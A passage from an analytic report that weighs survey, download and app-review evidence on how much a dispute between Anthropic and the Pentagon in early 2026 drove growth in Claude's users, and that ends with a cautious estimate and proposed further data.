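| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

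The number of people using Claude each week seems to have grown by almost half in ten days and then stayed at that level, including after ChatGPT retook first place. Epoch AI's survey covers the web as well as phones, which the download estimates do not, but only 50 to 90 people in each round used Claude. The upward trend is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.045), and it is not significant after correcting for having tested ten services. Epoch AI ran no round before 28 February and did not ask respondents for their reasons, and it states that the increase cannot be tied to any particular event.

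### Academic work

No academic study of the episode seems to have appeared by early December. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses the episode briefly and treats the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be more compatible than critics had assumed. It relies on press reports and tests no other explanation.

The data closest to this question come from *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026), which used software to sort 17,012 app reviews by topic and mood, including 5,037 reviews of Claude from March to May. Of the six chatbots, Claude had the highest share of negative reviews (47.7%), but it also had a core of enthusiasts. The complaints the study highlights are about sign-in trouble, prices, advertising and unreliable servers. The only geopolitical theme it found was about DeepSeek's Chinese origin.

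That is weak evidence against a political motive. Hossain and colleagues dropped every review of fewer than ten words, which removed two-thirds of the English reviews, mostly short praise. This would have excluded a short five-star review that only thanked Anthropic for standing firm. Their ChatGPT reviews all date from May, so the sample misses the one-star protests.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) examines which product qualities lead people to choose a chatbot. Its respondents rated Claude highest for technical tasks, although the lead over ChatGPT was not statistically significant, and marked it down for its interface and speed. The study appeared in March, so respondents probably answered before the break with the Pentagon, and their ratings show what Claude was already known for.

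Research on other companies suggests that political approval alone rarely raises sales this much. *Consuming Values* (2026) uses card payments to measure spending at firms that took political stances. In the month of the event, spending rose about 3% on average for every 25% of consumers who were aware of it. Claude's daily US users rose 167% in March. A large percentage rise was easier for Claude because it was free to try and still little known, but the difference also suggests that publicity and a good product caused much of the growth.

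### A cautious estimate

The dispute, including Anthropic's refusal, the blacklisting, OpenAI's deal and the publicity around all three, probably brought in between 40% and 60% of Claude's US downloads in March, and the lower end of that range is the safer estimate. Apptopia counts 7.4 million downloads that month and fewer than 3.2 million in February, so the increase made up at least 57% of March's total. If downloads would have grown by a third without the dispute, which is faster than Claude's website grew in an average month of 2025, the downloads beyond that growth would still be about 42% of the total.

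No comparable estimate is possible for the users Claude had by the summer, or for the separate effects of approval, anger and publicity. Anthropic could settle much of this with records it already holds. It could check Apptopia's explanation against its daily spending on app-install advertisements. The later activity of accounts opened between 27 February and 9 March would show what share of the summer's users joined during the dispute. Downloads by county would show whether Claude gained most where Democrats live, as Liaukonytė and colleagues did for Goya.

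Finding out why people downloaded Claude would require a survey that questions the same people more than once. *To quit or not to quit Twitter?* (Mak, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used one to study how Americans responded to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. It is too late to run the first round of such a survey on Claude, so the best substitute would be hourly sign-ups for 27 February, because Trump, Hegseth and Altman made their announcements at different times that day.
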